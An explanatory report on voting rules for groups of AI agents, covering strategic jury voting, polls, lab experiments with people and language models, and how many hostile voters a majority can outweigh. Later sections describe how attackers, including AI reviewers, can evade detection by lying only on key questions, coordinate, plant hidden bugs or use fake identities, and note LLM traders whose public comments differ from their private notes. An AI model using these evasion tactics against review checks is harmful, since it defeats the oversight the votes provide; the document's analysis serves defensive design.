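Gerardi and Yariv (2007) studied voting after discussion with any number of rounds and any kind of message. They proved that every voting rule short of unanimity then has the same set of equilibrium outcomes, because everyone can vote for whatever the discussion favoured, and no single voter can change the result by deviating. That set includes bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the theorem doesn't show that discussion leads to the right answer.

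Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the unanimity rule seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. Its defenders often argue that it forces jurors to listen to each other.

### Two rounds of voting

Han and colleagues propose a poll followed by a binding vote, designed for biased signals. They show that when a signal is wrong more than half the time in one situation, a large electorate with a single majority vote has no good equilibrium in which all voters follow the same rule without randomising. Such an equilibrium does exist when a poll comes first. Everyone reports their signal in the poll, sees the count, and then votes for whichever option now looks better.

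In their COVID-19 example, where a High signal has probability 0.9 under high risk and 0.6 under low risk, an honest poll favours the restrictive policy once the share of High signals exceeds

$$\frac{\log(0.4/0.1)}{\log\left(\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6}\right)} = \frac{\log 4}{\log 6} \approx 0.77$$

With 101 voters, that means at least 79 High signals. The group is then right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about half the time under a single round of sincere voting. Voters don't need the exact threshold, because in a large group any cutoff safely between 60% and 90% works, including the 75% they would have expected before the poll. This makes the method much easier to follow than randomising with exactly the right odds.

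Han and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of the two-round vote leads a large group to the right decision, but they count an arrangement as an equilibrium only if no group of voters can gain appreciably by changing strategy together. This excludes the case where everyone ignores the evidence, because all the voters can gain by changing together even though none can gain by changing alone. The theorem therefore assumes that voters can escape a bad arrangement, while McLennan's result leaves open whether they can.

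They also tried the method on groups of 40 language-model agents acting as recruiters, eight of whom had fixed preferences. When the signals were biased and the agents knew the exact probabilities, groups using the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 made the right decision in 56% of one-round votes and 88% of two-round votes. Groups using GPT-4o gained nothing from the poll. Agents seem to need to reason well about the poll to benefit from it, though each figure comes from only 50 votes and both models are now old.

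### Voters who want to be right themselves

The voters discussed so far care only about the group's decision. Many real committee members also want their own vote to look right in hindsight. *When Voters Like to be Right* (Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek, 2021) shows that this desire can eliminate the benefit of voting in a group.

In their example, option a is right with prior probability 80%, and each member's signal is right 75% of the time. A member whose signal favors b should still believe that a is right with probability 4/7, or about 57%. If she wants her own vote to be correct, she will therefore vote for a regardless of her signal. A member who cares only about the group's decision will sometimes vote for b, because she considers what the others' signals would be if her vote decided the outcome.

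Suppose members get 100 points if the group is right and 1 point if their own vote is right. The 100 points matter more in a small group, but in a large group a vote so rarely changes the outcome that the 1 point matters more, and everyone votes for a. The group is then no more accurate than the prior, however many signals its members hold.

Larger private rewards cause this in smaller groups. When being individually right is worth half as much as the group being right, the last equilibrium in which members use their signals disappears at 23 members, a realistic size for the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. A majority of the 23 would be right 99.5% of the time if they all followed their signals, but is right 80% of the time when they all vote with the prior.

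Laslier and Weibull find that a slight preference for honest voting helps large groups, but they assume each voter's signal is strong enough to change what she would choose alone. Midjord and colleagues find that when this holds, private rewards also help, because they make following one's signal the only equilibrium in large groups. The trouble arises when the prior is stronger than any one signal, as it often is when the thing to be detected is rare.

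Midjord and colleagues' formula also suggests rewarding voters more for being right about the less likely option. In the earlier case where one program in twenty has a bug and tests are right 80% of the time, equal rewards lead a large group of reviewers to vote "no bug" every time. They will vote as their tests indicate if a correct "bug" vote is rewarded between about 5 and 76 times as much as a correct "no bug" vote. A majority of eleven reviewers voting this way is right 98.8% of the time, compared with 95% if they all vote "no bug" every time.

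This may apply to language models, since developers often train them by rewarding each model for its own correct answers. If models also try to be individually correct when they vote in a group, agents looking for rare faults might all give the most likely answer and leave their evidence out of the vote. This is an inference from the theory, as Midjord and colleagues write about human committees, and trained models may not treat a group vote like a training question. For example, if half the programs in the training data had bugs, a model might have learned to follow its tests even where bugs are rare.

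Laslier and Weibull suggest another way to encourage sincere voting. If one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, each voter should vote as though deciding alone, because her vote matters only if it is drawn. That rule ignores everyone else's evidence, but they show that adding a slight random element to majority rule is enough to make sincere voting the only equilibrium, while a large group is still almost certain to be right. This method works only under the same conditions as a preference for honesty.

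### Rules to avoid

For agents that share one goal, the worst choice is a secret one-round ballot in which one agent's vote is enough to settle the matter. Software teams may like such a rule for safety, as when any one of eleven reviewers can block a release. If the reviewers' tests are right 80% of the time and they vote sincerely, they will block 91% of sound programs. If they vote strategically, they will start ignoring failed tests. A veto makes more sense when reviewers can find something close to proof, such as an input that reliably crashes the program, and use the veto only then.

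Simple majority rule is also a poor default when one answer is much more likely beforehand, or when agents' signals are more reliable if one answer is correct than if the other is. A designer who knows these probabilities can calculate the vote threshold at which it is an equilibrium for agents to vote according to their signals. If the probabilities are unknown, the designer can take a poll first, with each agent committing to its first vote before it sees any others. This lets agents share their evidence without the long discussions that slightly lowered accuracy in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments.

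Scoring agents on their individual votes is also risky when one answer is correct much more often than the other, unless a correct vote for the rarer answer earns proportionally more points.

However, a poll gives more influence to any agent that doesn't share the goal. Han and colleagues note that voters who want the same option regardless of the truth have a reason to back it in the first round too, so that the others mistake their votes for evidence.

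## Do people and language models vote strategically in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, many people vote against their own evidence when the voting rule gives them a reason to. They do so about as often as theory predicts in juries of three, but less often than predicted in juries of six. The evidence on language models is much more limited, because experiments so far have mostly tested only parts of the skill of voting strategically.

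The usual experiment uses an urn in place of a defendant. The experimenter randomly picks one of two urns, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue, and privately shows each subject one ball from it. The subjects then vote on whether the urn is mostly red or mostly blue, and all of them earn more if the group is right. Under the unanimity rule, the group chooses red only if everyone votes red, so a red ball serves as a guilty signal and a blue ball as an innocent one.

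### Juries of three and six

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran this game with groups of three and six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without a straw poll before the vote. Each juror's signal was right 70% of the time. Under majority rule, jurors have no reason to vote against such signals. Under unanimity without a poll, the equilibrium formula given earlier implies that jurors with innocent signals vote guilty 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six.

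In *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2023) ran unanimous juries of the same sizes with 96 students at the University of Mannheim, using signals that were right two-thirds of the time. They compared their results with those of the earlier experiment. Each cell below gives the equilibrium prediction, then the observed rate.

| Experiment | Jurors | Guilty votes on an innocent signal | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
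|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 3 | 31% / 36% | 14% / 19% | 50% / 53% |
| Guarnaschelli and colleagues | 6 | 65% / 48% | 19% / 3% | 48% / 73% |
| Çelebi and Penczynski | 3 | 32% / 32% | 16% / 16% | 54% / 57% |
| Çelebi and Penczynski | 6 | 66% / 36% | 21% / 2% | 52% / 86% |

Subjects who received an innocent signal voted guilty a third to a half of the time, which sincere voters would never do. But the subjects hardly adjusted to the size of the jury. Neither experiment found a significant difference between three jurors and six, although the rate should double in equilibrium.

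As a result, the verdicts in the larger juries went wrong in a different way from the one Feddersen and Pesendorfer had feared. In their model, a unanimous jury of six convicts more innocent defendants than a jury of three. In both experiments it convicted far fewer, and acquitted most of the guilty. (Çelebi and Penczynski calculated their verdict rates from how often subjects voted each way, while Guarnaschelli and colleagues counted actual verdicts.)

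Unanimity still made the groups less accurate. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, the error rates in the table mean that juries of six were right 62% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the second. A single subject following her own signal would have been right 70% and 67% of the time. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) reports that majority rule did better than unanimity in the first experiment.

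Some of the extra acquittals came from jurors who voted innocent on a guilty signal, which no juror does in equilibrium. In juries of six, jurors with guilty signals did this about 10% of the time in both experiments. Under the unanimity rule, one such vote is enough to acquit, so if all six jurors have guilty signals and each has a 10% chance of voting innocent, the jury acquits 47% of the time.

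Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained the discrepancy with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players understand the game but sometimes make mistakes. Players make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their expected payoff, and they take other players' mistakes into account. Çelebi and Penczynski suspected instead that jurors differ in how far they think the problem through.

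### How many steps jurors reason

Their model sorts jurors into levels. A level-0 juror votes without regard to her signal. A level-1 juror assumes that everyone else is at level 0, so the others' votes carry no information and she follows her signal. A level-2 juror assumes that the others follow their signals. Her vote then changes the verdict only if all of them have guilty signals. Those would outweigh an innocent signal of her own, so she votes guilty whatever she sees. A level-3 juror assumes that everyone else votes guilty whatever they see, so she follows her signal.

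Researchers can't tell these types apart from votes alone, because levels 1 and 3 vote alike and a level-0 juror may vote guilty for no reason. So Çelebi and Penczynski had two subjects act as one juror. Each suggested a vote and wrote a message to justify it. The partners then swapped messages, and each made a final choice. The computer picked one of the two choices to count, which gave both partners a reason to explain themselves well. Two research assistants then assigned a level to each message without being told the vote that went with it, and eventually agreed on the level for 93% of the messages.

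They put 21% of the messages at level 0, 49% at level 1, 29% at level 2 and 2% at level 3. The votes closely matched these labels. When their signal was innocent, level-1 jurors voted guilty between 3% and 9% of the time, depending on the version of the game, and level-2 jurors did so between 91% and 100% of the time.

This makes the perfect match for juries of three in the table look partly accidental. Some of the guilty votes on innocent signals came from level-0 jurors, and a few were mistakes by level-1 jurors. Excluding these votes lowers the rate of strategic voting to 20% in juries of three and 22% in juries of six.

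People may infer less from being pivotal than even the level-2 messages suggest. One of the paper's examples reads: "I'd take red, because if any other is taking blue, it'll be blue anyways." The writer has noticed that a red vote matters only when everyone else votes red, but doesn't say that so many red votes would be evidence of a red urn. A juror can vote strategically without making that inference, simply because a blue vote seems to give the group no chance of choosing red.

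Subjects reasoned further when the game was simpler. In half of the rounds, the experimenters drew the balls without replacement, so that exactly two of the three signals in a small jury were right. A juror with a blue ball who supposes that both of the others have red ones can then be certain that the urn is red. In these rounds, 36% of messages reached level 2, compared with 22% when the draws were independent. Going from three jurors to six raised the share of level-0 messages from 14% to 28%. A larger jury needs more strategic votes in equilibrium, but a smaller share of its jurors seems able to work out why.

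These shares may not hold for other juries. The classification leaves out the 29% of decisions in which subjects sent no message. Nearly half of the subjects had some training in game theory, which probably raised the level of reasoning. Still, the messages show the jurors' thinking better than the votes do, and the level model explains why strategic voting hardly rises with jury size. The equilibrium model can explain this only with added errors.

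The mixture of types also helps the jury. Çelebi and Penczynski calculate that a jury of three makes the fewest errors when 32% of the population it is drawn from is at level 2 and the rest at level 1. For a jury of six, the best share at level 2 is 66%. These shares match the equilibrium rates of strategic voting. In equilibrium every juror randomises, but juries are just as accurate when some people in the population always follow their signals and the others never do.

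### Talking before the vote

Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that a straw poll before the vote removed most of the difference between majority rule and unanimity. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested the effect of discussion under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members wanted the same decision and in groups whose members didn't. Without discussion, the rules produced different outcomes, in the direction the theory predicts. Discussion made the outcomes much more alike and improved decisions under all three rules.

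Subjects in that experiment mostly told the truth, even when their interests conflicted and the theory gave them reasons to lie. They may dislike lying, or they may not see what they could gain by it. *Why Do Committees Work?* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2023) helps separate these explanations with a game that pays members extra for voting one way.

Three subjects each saw a signal that was right 60% of the time. Each sent the others a message, "red" or "blue", and then voted. In one version, everyone earned 40 points if the group chose the right colour, and anyone who voted red earned another 10 whatever the outcome. Suppose all three report blue signals and plan to vote blue under majority rule. None of them is pivotal, so each can switch to red and collect the bonus without changing the decision. If all three switch, the group chooses red despite strong evidence for blue. Under unanimity,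 where blue needs all three votes, no one can collect the bonus without changing the decision.

With the bonus at 15 points and the common reward at 35, messages carry no information in the equilibrium under majority rule and everyone votes red, so the group is right half the time. It would be right 65% of the time if its members reported honestly and voted with the majority of the messages.

The subjects behaved more like the honest group. They mostly told the truth, correctly expected others to do so, and tended to vote with the majority of the messages. Breitmoser and Valasek conclude that a dislike of lying can't fully explain this, since a subject could have reported her signal honestly and still voted for the bonus. Subjects didn't do this because they greatly overestimated how likely their votes were to be pivotal.

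Such a mistake would be harmless if a voter cared only about the outcome. If she is also paid for her own vote, the probability that it changes the decision matters, because she is weighing that chance against a sure bonus. Breitmoser and Valasek attribute the mistake to overreaction, meaning that people adjust their beliefs too much in response to new information. Their standard equilibrium model with random errors accounts for about 40% of the observed behaviour, and allowing for overreaction raises this to 87%.

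Some subjects exploited the others. The 2017 paper, which reports an experiment of the same design, classified 20–26% of subjects under majority rule as free-riders, who tended to claim a blue signal whatever they had seen and then vote red. Under unanimity, the estimated share was zero, and groups made better decisions than under majority rule. The authors believed this was the first experiment in which unanimity clearly outperformed majority rule. So the ranking of the two rules depends on what members are paid for. Unanimity does worse in a secret ballot among people who care only about the verdict, but it can do better when members talk first and each has something to gain from her own vote.

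### Language models and computed manipulations

A language model might vote more strategically than a student because it can apply Bayes' rule easily. It might also vote less strategically, if its training has made it report its own best answer whatever the voting rule. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for a related skill.

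Each problem is an election with five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives its own ranking of the candidates, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties, and it returns a ballot. Suppose each voter names one candidate, the other four voters split evenly between A and B, and ties go to A. A model that prefers C to B and B to A does better by voting for B, because a vote for C would let A win the tie.

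These elections are small enough for a program to find the model's best ballot by trying every one it could cast, at most 120. The benchmark contains 600 elections under five voting rules. In half of them, the model can get a better winner by voting insincerely. It can't in the rest, so the benchmark can also detect models that misreport their preferences when doing so doesn't help them. The instructions come in four versions, which tell the model to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember the importance of honest voting, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

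The paper describes how to test four language models but gives no scores for them, only the scores that simple policies would achieve. Sincere voting never produces a profitable manipulation, choosing a valid ballot at random produces one in 22% of the elections where one exists, and exhaustive search always finds one in those elections. The success rate of random choice ranges from 13% under the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place in each ranking, to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. A model that successfully manipulated 25% of instant-runoff elections would therefore do worse than random choice.

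Even a perfect score on the benchmark would be weak evidence about juries. The model is given a preference and sees every other ballot, so it has nothing to infer. The group has no right answer to find, and the model is trying to get the outcome it prefers. With only two options, such a voter could never gain under majority rule by backing the one it likes less. A juror has only two options and can't see the other ballots, so her only difficulty is inferring what the other jurors have seen. Success on the benchmark would show that a model can calculate the effect of a ballot, a skill that is also useful to an adversarial voter.

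### Inferring what others know from prices

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) comes closer to testing the inference that a juror needs. In its experiment, three language-model agents received private signals and took turns trading on a yes-or-no question. A "Yes" share paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 otherwise, so its price could be read as the market's probability of yes. An automated market maker set prices so that an agent thinking only about the current round would do best to move the price to its own probability of yes. The agents' signals together always determined the answer, so a market of perfect reasoners would end at a price of 0 or 1.

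In one version, each agent knows one of three signals, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the answer is "yes" only if all three signals are. Suppose all three are "yes". The first agent sees its own signal and moves the price to 0.25, the chance that the other two are also "yes". The second agent infers the first agent's signal from the price, combines it with its own and moves the price to 0.5. The third agent infers both earlier signals and moves the price to 1. An easier version, where two "yes" signals are enough, requires each agent to infer only one other signal.

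The hardest version is a disguised form of the logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat except their own. Each agent sees the other two signals but not its own, and the answer is yes if exactly two of the three are "yes". All three are "yes", so the answer is no. The first agent sees two "yes" signals, can't tell whether its own makes three, and sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that it didn't see two "no" signals, because it would then have set the price at 0. The second agent is also uncertain and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third signal had been "no", the second agent could have worked out the answer and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. The third agent can therefore infer from the unchanged price that its own signal is "yes" and that the answer is no.

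Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and several small or inexpensive models. The median probability on the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the version that required inferring two signals, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hat puzzle. More than 19% of the hat puzzle markets ended with a probability of almost 1 on the wrong answer.

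In April 2026, he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the strongest models. They reached the right answer more often than the earlier models in the three easier versions but failed about as often in the hat puzzle. In that puzzle, they tended to leave the price near 0.5 instead of becoming confident in the wrong answer.

Galanis compares this limit with experiments on people, most of whom manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think. Voting strategically on a jury that must be unanimous takes only about that much. A juror has to see that the others' guilty votes would come from guilty signals, and that these would outweigh her own signal. Models that can infer two signals from two prices can probably do this if someone points out the case to consider. But the market experiments don't test whether models would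 think of that case unprompted, because a trader sees the price move, whereas a juror votes without seeing the other votes and has to imagine for herself that they are evenly split or all guilty.

They also suggest that agents may be slow to share what they know. Neither letting the agents post public comments nor telling them to plan for later rounds had a significant effect on accuracy. In 99% of markets, the public comments were on average shorter than the agents' private notes and differed from them in content, which Galanis interprets as hoarding information. Length is a weak sign of concealment, since a short comment can still reveal a signal. He also had a language model judge how much each comment revealed about its author's signal. By this measure, agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets where rounds 3 and 6 weren't the last, so he doubts that they were following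 a plan. Agents with a common goal might be more forthcoming than these traders, who compete for profit.

### The missing jury experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that has language models play the unanimous jury game on private signals and records how often they vote against those signals. Han and colleagues' recruiter agents did vote on private signals. Groups running on DeepSeek R1 did poorly in one-round votes when the signals were biased, which hints that the agents mostly followed their signals, but a group's accuracy is poor evidence of how each member voted.

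It is still unknown whether a model whose goal is a correct group decision will consider at all when its vote would be pivotal. A designer who assumes sincere votes when choosing a threshold will mispredict the group's error rates if the agents vote strategically. Relying on strategic voting to make up for a badly chosen rule is also risky, because the agents may not vote that way.

Copies of one model could also do worse than the students even if they were equally capable. Human juries benefit from a mixture of people who follow their signals and people who vote guilty regardless, which six copies that all reason alike would lack. Under unanimity, six level-1 copies would acquit most guilty defendants, as any sincere jury of that size does, and six level-2 copies would convict everyone. Random variation between the copies' answers might supply some of the missing variety, but not necessarily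 the right amount.

Designers can test their own agents cheaply by giving an agent an innocent signal, telling it how accurate the signals are and how many others will vote, and comparing how often it votes guilty under majority rule and under unanimity. It would be best to present the problem as the task the agents will actually do, such as reviewing code, rather than as a jury trial. In Galanis's first experiment, the models could describe the hat puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it directly, but none of the agents' comments showed that they had recognised it in the market.

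## How many deliberately wrong voters can a majority vote outweigh?

Hostile voters, unlike strategic jurors, want the wrong verdict, and if they know the right answer they can vote against it every time. A majority vote can outweigh a few such voters, and how many depends mainly on how often the honest voters are right.

Suppose f of the n voters always choose the wrong one of two options, while the other n − f vote independently and are each right with probability p. Suppose also that somebody trustworthy counts every ballot exactly once. (Without a trusted counter, a group needs more than two-thirds honest members just to be sure of reaching agreement.)

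### The limit in a large group

Only honest voters cast correct votes, so the average share of correct votes is (1 − f/n)p. As in the jury theorem, a large majority is almost certain to be right if that share is above one half. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{f}{n} < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

The limit on the share of hostile voters is 1/6 when each honest voter is right with probability p = 0.6, 1/3 when p = 0.75 and 4/9 when p = 0.9. Even if honest voters never make mistakes, hostile voters must be fewer than half of the group. If their share is above the limit, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

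A hundred honest voters who are right 60% of the time produce about 60 correct votes and 40 wrong ones, a lead of 20. Twenty hostile voters erase that lead, even though they make up only one-sixth of the group. Each hostile voter therefore cancels out five honest ones. In general, if honest voters are right with probability p, each hostile voter cancels out 1/(2p − 1) of them, which is two at p = 0.75 and 1.25 at p = 0.9.

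The limit follows from a more general jury theorem. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) proves that, for independent voters, the probability that the majority is right still approaches one as the group grows if their average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin, even if some voters fall below it. The paper traces this result to work from 1989. If f of the n voters are always wrong, they have a competence of zero, so the group's average is (1 − f/n)p, where p is the competence of the other voters.

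They also report that among groups with the same average competence above one half, the group whose members are all equally competent does worst. For example, ten honest voters with p = 0.9 and five hostile ones have an average competence of 0.6, and their majority is right 93% of the time. Fifteen honest voters with p = 0.6 have the same average, but their majority is right only 79% of the time. The number of correct votes varies less in the first group because the hostile voters are always wrong and the honest ones are usually right.

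If honest voters are more accurate in one situation than in the other, the share of hostile voters that a majority vote can outweigh also differs. With the earlier tests that catch 70% of bugs and pass 80% of sound programs, a majority vote of reviewers can outweigh up to 37.5% hostile voters when the program is sound, but only about 29% when it has a bug. An attacker who wants a bug to go unnoticed only has to exceed the 29% limit.

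### Groups of eleven

For small groups, the exact probability comes from the formula behind the jury theorem, with only the honest voters able to supply the correct votes:

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n-f} \binom{n-f}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-f-k}$$

Magureanu and Usher (2024), in *Consensus learning*, give this formula for voters they call "perfectly Byzantine", meaning that they know the right answer and always give the wrong one. (In computer science, a Byzantine member of a group is one that may behave in any way at all.) With eleven voters, the majority is right this often:

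| Hostile voters out of 11 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 97% | over 99% |
| 1 | 63% | 92% | over 99% |
| 2 | 48% | 83% | 99% |
| 3 | 32% | 68% | 96% |
| 4 | 16% | 44% | 85% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% | 53% |

The large-group limit is a poor guide to whether a vote among eleven is worth holding. At p = 0.9, four hostile voters are within the limit, but the group is right 85% of the time, less often than one honest voter deciding alone. The same is true of three hostile voters at p = 0.75. Slightly exceeding the limit also doesn't always make a small group wrong more often than right. At p = 0.9, five hostile voters out of eleven exceed the limit of 4/9, but the majority is still right slightly more than half the time.

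Magureanu and Usher also compare a single majority count with a protocol in which voters repeatedly ask a few random others for their answers and switch if enough of them disagree. They prove that the single count is at least as accurate against perfectly Byzantine voters, provided p is above one half and the attackers alone are too few to make a voter switch.

### Whether a larger group helps

Adding enough honest voters makes a fixed number of attackers nearly harmless. If each honest voter is right with probability p = 0.6, the majority in a group of eleven with two hostile voters is right 48% of the time. In a group of 101 with two hostile voters, the majority is right more than 96% of the time, close to the 98% it would achieve without them.

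The result is very different if the number of attackers grows with the group. Suppose one voter in five is hostile, slightly above the limit for p = 0.6. The majority is right 48% of the time with five voters, 42% with 25, 32% with 105 and only 7% with 1,005. This group reaches a correct majority only by chance, and chance has less influence in larger groups. A designer who tried to fix bad decisions by adding more voters from the same source would make them worse.

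When the hostile share is below the limit, a larger group is more likely to be right, but accuracy improves slowly if the share is close to the limit. At p = 0.6, a group of 101 with 15 hostile voters is right about 60% of the time, while a group of 10,001 with 1,500 hostile voters is right about 99% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström's theorem still holds if the margin shrinks as the group grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of n.

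Research on crowdsourcing, where many people label the same pictures or texts for small payments, gives a sense of the cost. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses a standard bound on the probability that a majority is wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \le 2e^{-n(1-2\bar\eta)^2/2}$$

Here η̄ is the voters' average error rate. At p = 0.6 without attackers, η̄ is 0.4 and the squared term is 0.04. If 10% of voters are hostile, η̄ rises to 0.46 and the squared term falls to 0.0064. The group then needs about six times as many voters for the same guarantee, even though the hostile share is well within the limit.

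In large groups, accuracy should therefore stay high as the share of hostile voters rises, then drop sharply near the limit. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) describes such a drop in labelling accuracy when a crowd contains too many careless or malicious workers.

### What the attackers know

An attacker may not know the right answer. Suppose three of the eleven voters are bad, and the others have p = 0.6. The damage depends on how the bad voters choose their votes:

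| The three bad voters | Majority of eleven is right | Share a large majority can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at random | 69% | any share below 100% |
| Reverse their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time | 62% | less than 1/2 |
| Know the right answer and vote against it | 32% | less than 1/6 |

Random votes tend to cancel each other out. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which a small share of voters always know the answer and everyone else guesses. If the group is large enough, the majority is still almost certain to be right, a result sometimes called the miracle of aggregation. However, the group may have to be very large. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) shows that the number of answers majority voting needs per task can grow as 1/q², where q measures the quality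 of the crowd. If q is the share of workers who always know the answer, halving it quadruples the number of answers needed.

An attacker who only reverses its own judgement votes correctly by accident whenever that judgement is wrong. If it judges as well as the honest voters, it cancels out exactly one of them, so the limit is half the voters, whatever p is. Engineers who study sensor networks reached the same figure. In their model, sensors send yes-or-no reports to a centre that decides, for instance, whether a radio channel is in use. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) calls the centre blind if the reports contain no information about the truth and it has to rely on prior probabilities alone. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) finds that attackers who always reverse their own findings blind the centre once they make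 up half the sensors. If they reverse them only half the time, their reports are random, and they can't blind the centre as long as any honest sensor remains.

Attackers who know the correct answer can make the votes uninformative with fewer voters than attackers who don't. Suppose each honest voter is right with probability p = 0.6, and one-sixth of all voters always vote wrongly. The other five-sixths are right 60% of the time, so half of all votes are correct on average. The expected split is then even whichever option is right, and no way of counting these ballots can recover the answer. A larger group of attackers can keep the split even by voting wrongly only part of the time. So for a single question with anonymous votes, 1 − 1/(2p) is the limit on the share of attackers that can be tolerated, both for majority rule and for every voting rule that treats the two options as equally likely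 beforehand.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) describes a result by other engineers that puts the limit at 50%, even for attackers who know the truth. That limit can't hold when each sensor votes once, unless honest sensors are never wrong. It is plausible if each sensor sends many reports about the same situation, because an honest sensor's combined reports then almost always reveal the truth, much as if p were close to 1.

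Attackers often know the right answer, as when a reviewer planted the bug itself. A designer should therefore measure p on the kind of bug an attacker would plant. If honest reviewers catch 90% of ordinary bugs but only 60% of well-hidden ones, they can outweigh a hostile share of just under four-ninths on ordinary bugs, but only just under one-sixth on well-hidden ones.

Some voters reverse their answers by accident. The 2016 paper on crowd labelling also counts workers as malicious if they do this because they misunderstand the task. An AI agent that mixes up the numbers for "bug" and "no bug" would do the same damage as one that reverses its judgement on purpose.

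### Lying only when it matters

An attacker that lies on every question is easy to spot once some of the right answers are known, so it is usually better off lying only on the questions it cares about.

Suppose three attackers in a group of eleven know all the answers but deliberately vote wrong on one question in ten, and the eight honest voters have p = 0.6. The group is right on 32% of those questions, the same accuracy it would have overall if the attackers always voted wrong. It is right on 95% of the other questions, where the attackers vote correctly. Its overall accuracy is 89%, compared with 75% if all eleven voters were honest. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the attackers helped. The attackers would also look better individually, since each is right on 90% of questions and each honest voter on 60%.

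Attackers who know less can hide almost as well. If they vote honestly with p = 0.6 on nine questions out of ten and wrongly on the tenth, they are right 54% of the time. Over a hundred questions, luck typically shifts an honest voter's score by about five points, so a six-point gap is weak evidence that a voter is an attacker.

In research on sensor networks, *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* assumes that hostile sensors secretly coordinate with each other and sometimes behave honestly to avoid detection. Kallas describes a "hit-and-run" attacker that estimates how suspicious it looks, lies while the estimate is low, and reports honestly when the estimate gets too high. He considers the original version of this attack unrealistic because the attacker has to know what the other sensors reported.

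The limit of 1 − 1/(2p) therefore applies to each question separately. A group may be well below this limit on nearly every question and still lose the few votes the attackers want to win.

### More than two options

When there are several possible answers and the one with the most votes wins, honest voters who make mistakes may not all choose the same wrong answer. This makes it harder for attackers to win. If honest mistakes scatter evenly over the m − 1 wrong answers and all the hostile voters back one of those, that answer gets (n − f)(1 − p)/(m − 1) honest votes on average plus f hostile ones. The correct answer gets (n − f)p votes, so it wins in a large group if

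$$\frac{f}{n-f} < p - \frac{1-p}{m-1}$$

With p = 0.6 and five options, the right-hand side is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so there can be up to one hostile voter for every two honest ones, or a third of the group. With only two options, the limit is a sixth. Having more options also helps small groups. In a group of eleven with three hostile voters, the correct answer gets more votes than any other about 62% of the time with five options, compared with 32% with two.

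A group can outweigh some hostile voters even when its honest voters are right less than half the time. With p = 0.4 and five options, the correct answer gets 40% of the honest votes and each wrong answer gets 15%, so the group can outweigh a hostile share of up to one-fifth.

The higher limit depends on honest voters' mistakes being scattered across the wrong answers. If w is the share of honest votes that go to the most popular wrong answer, attackers do best by voting for that answer, and the condition becomes f/(n − f) < p − w. If every honest mistake falls on the same answer, w is 1 − p and the limit at p = 0.6 drops back to one-sixth, however many options there are. Trick questions or shared training can cause this. Before relying on the higher limit, a designer should check how often agents that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer.

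Attackers also have to coordinate. With p = 0.6 and five options, if hostile votes and honest mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong answers, the correct answer wins until two-thirds of the voters are hostile. But someone who controls several programs can easily coordinate them by giving them all the same instruction. Attackers may be less effective if they don't know the right answer. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) studies sensors that report one of several symbols and attackers that replace their own symbol with another. If such attackers are as accurate as the honest voters and choose the replacement at random, they would have to make up four-fifths of a large group to keep the correct answer from winning among five options.

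Under a rule that requires more than half of all votes, with p = 0.6 and five options, a large group chooses the correct answer only if fewer than one-sixth of its voters are hostile. It chooses the attackers' answer only if more than four-ninths are hostile. Between those fractions, it reaches no decision. This rule may be worth using if the question can go to a person instead, but it also lets a fairly small hostile minority block every decision.

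### Fake identities

So far the number of voters has been fixed. If anyone can join, an attacker can register under many names and vote under each one. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Even a trustworthy vote counter would count all of these votes, since each comes from a registered voter.

With two options and h honest voters, each correct with probability p, an attacker who knows the right answer needs about h(2p − 1) fake identities to cancel the honest voters' average lead. Against 100 honest voters, that is 20 identities at p = 0.6 and 80 at p = 0.9. The number needed rises with the honest voters' accuracy but never exceeds the number of honest voters.

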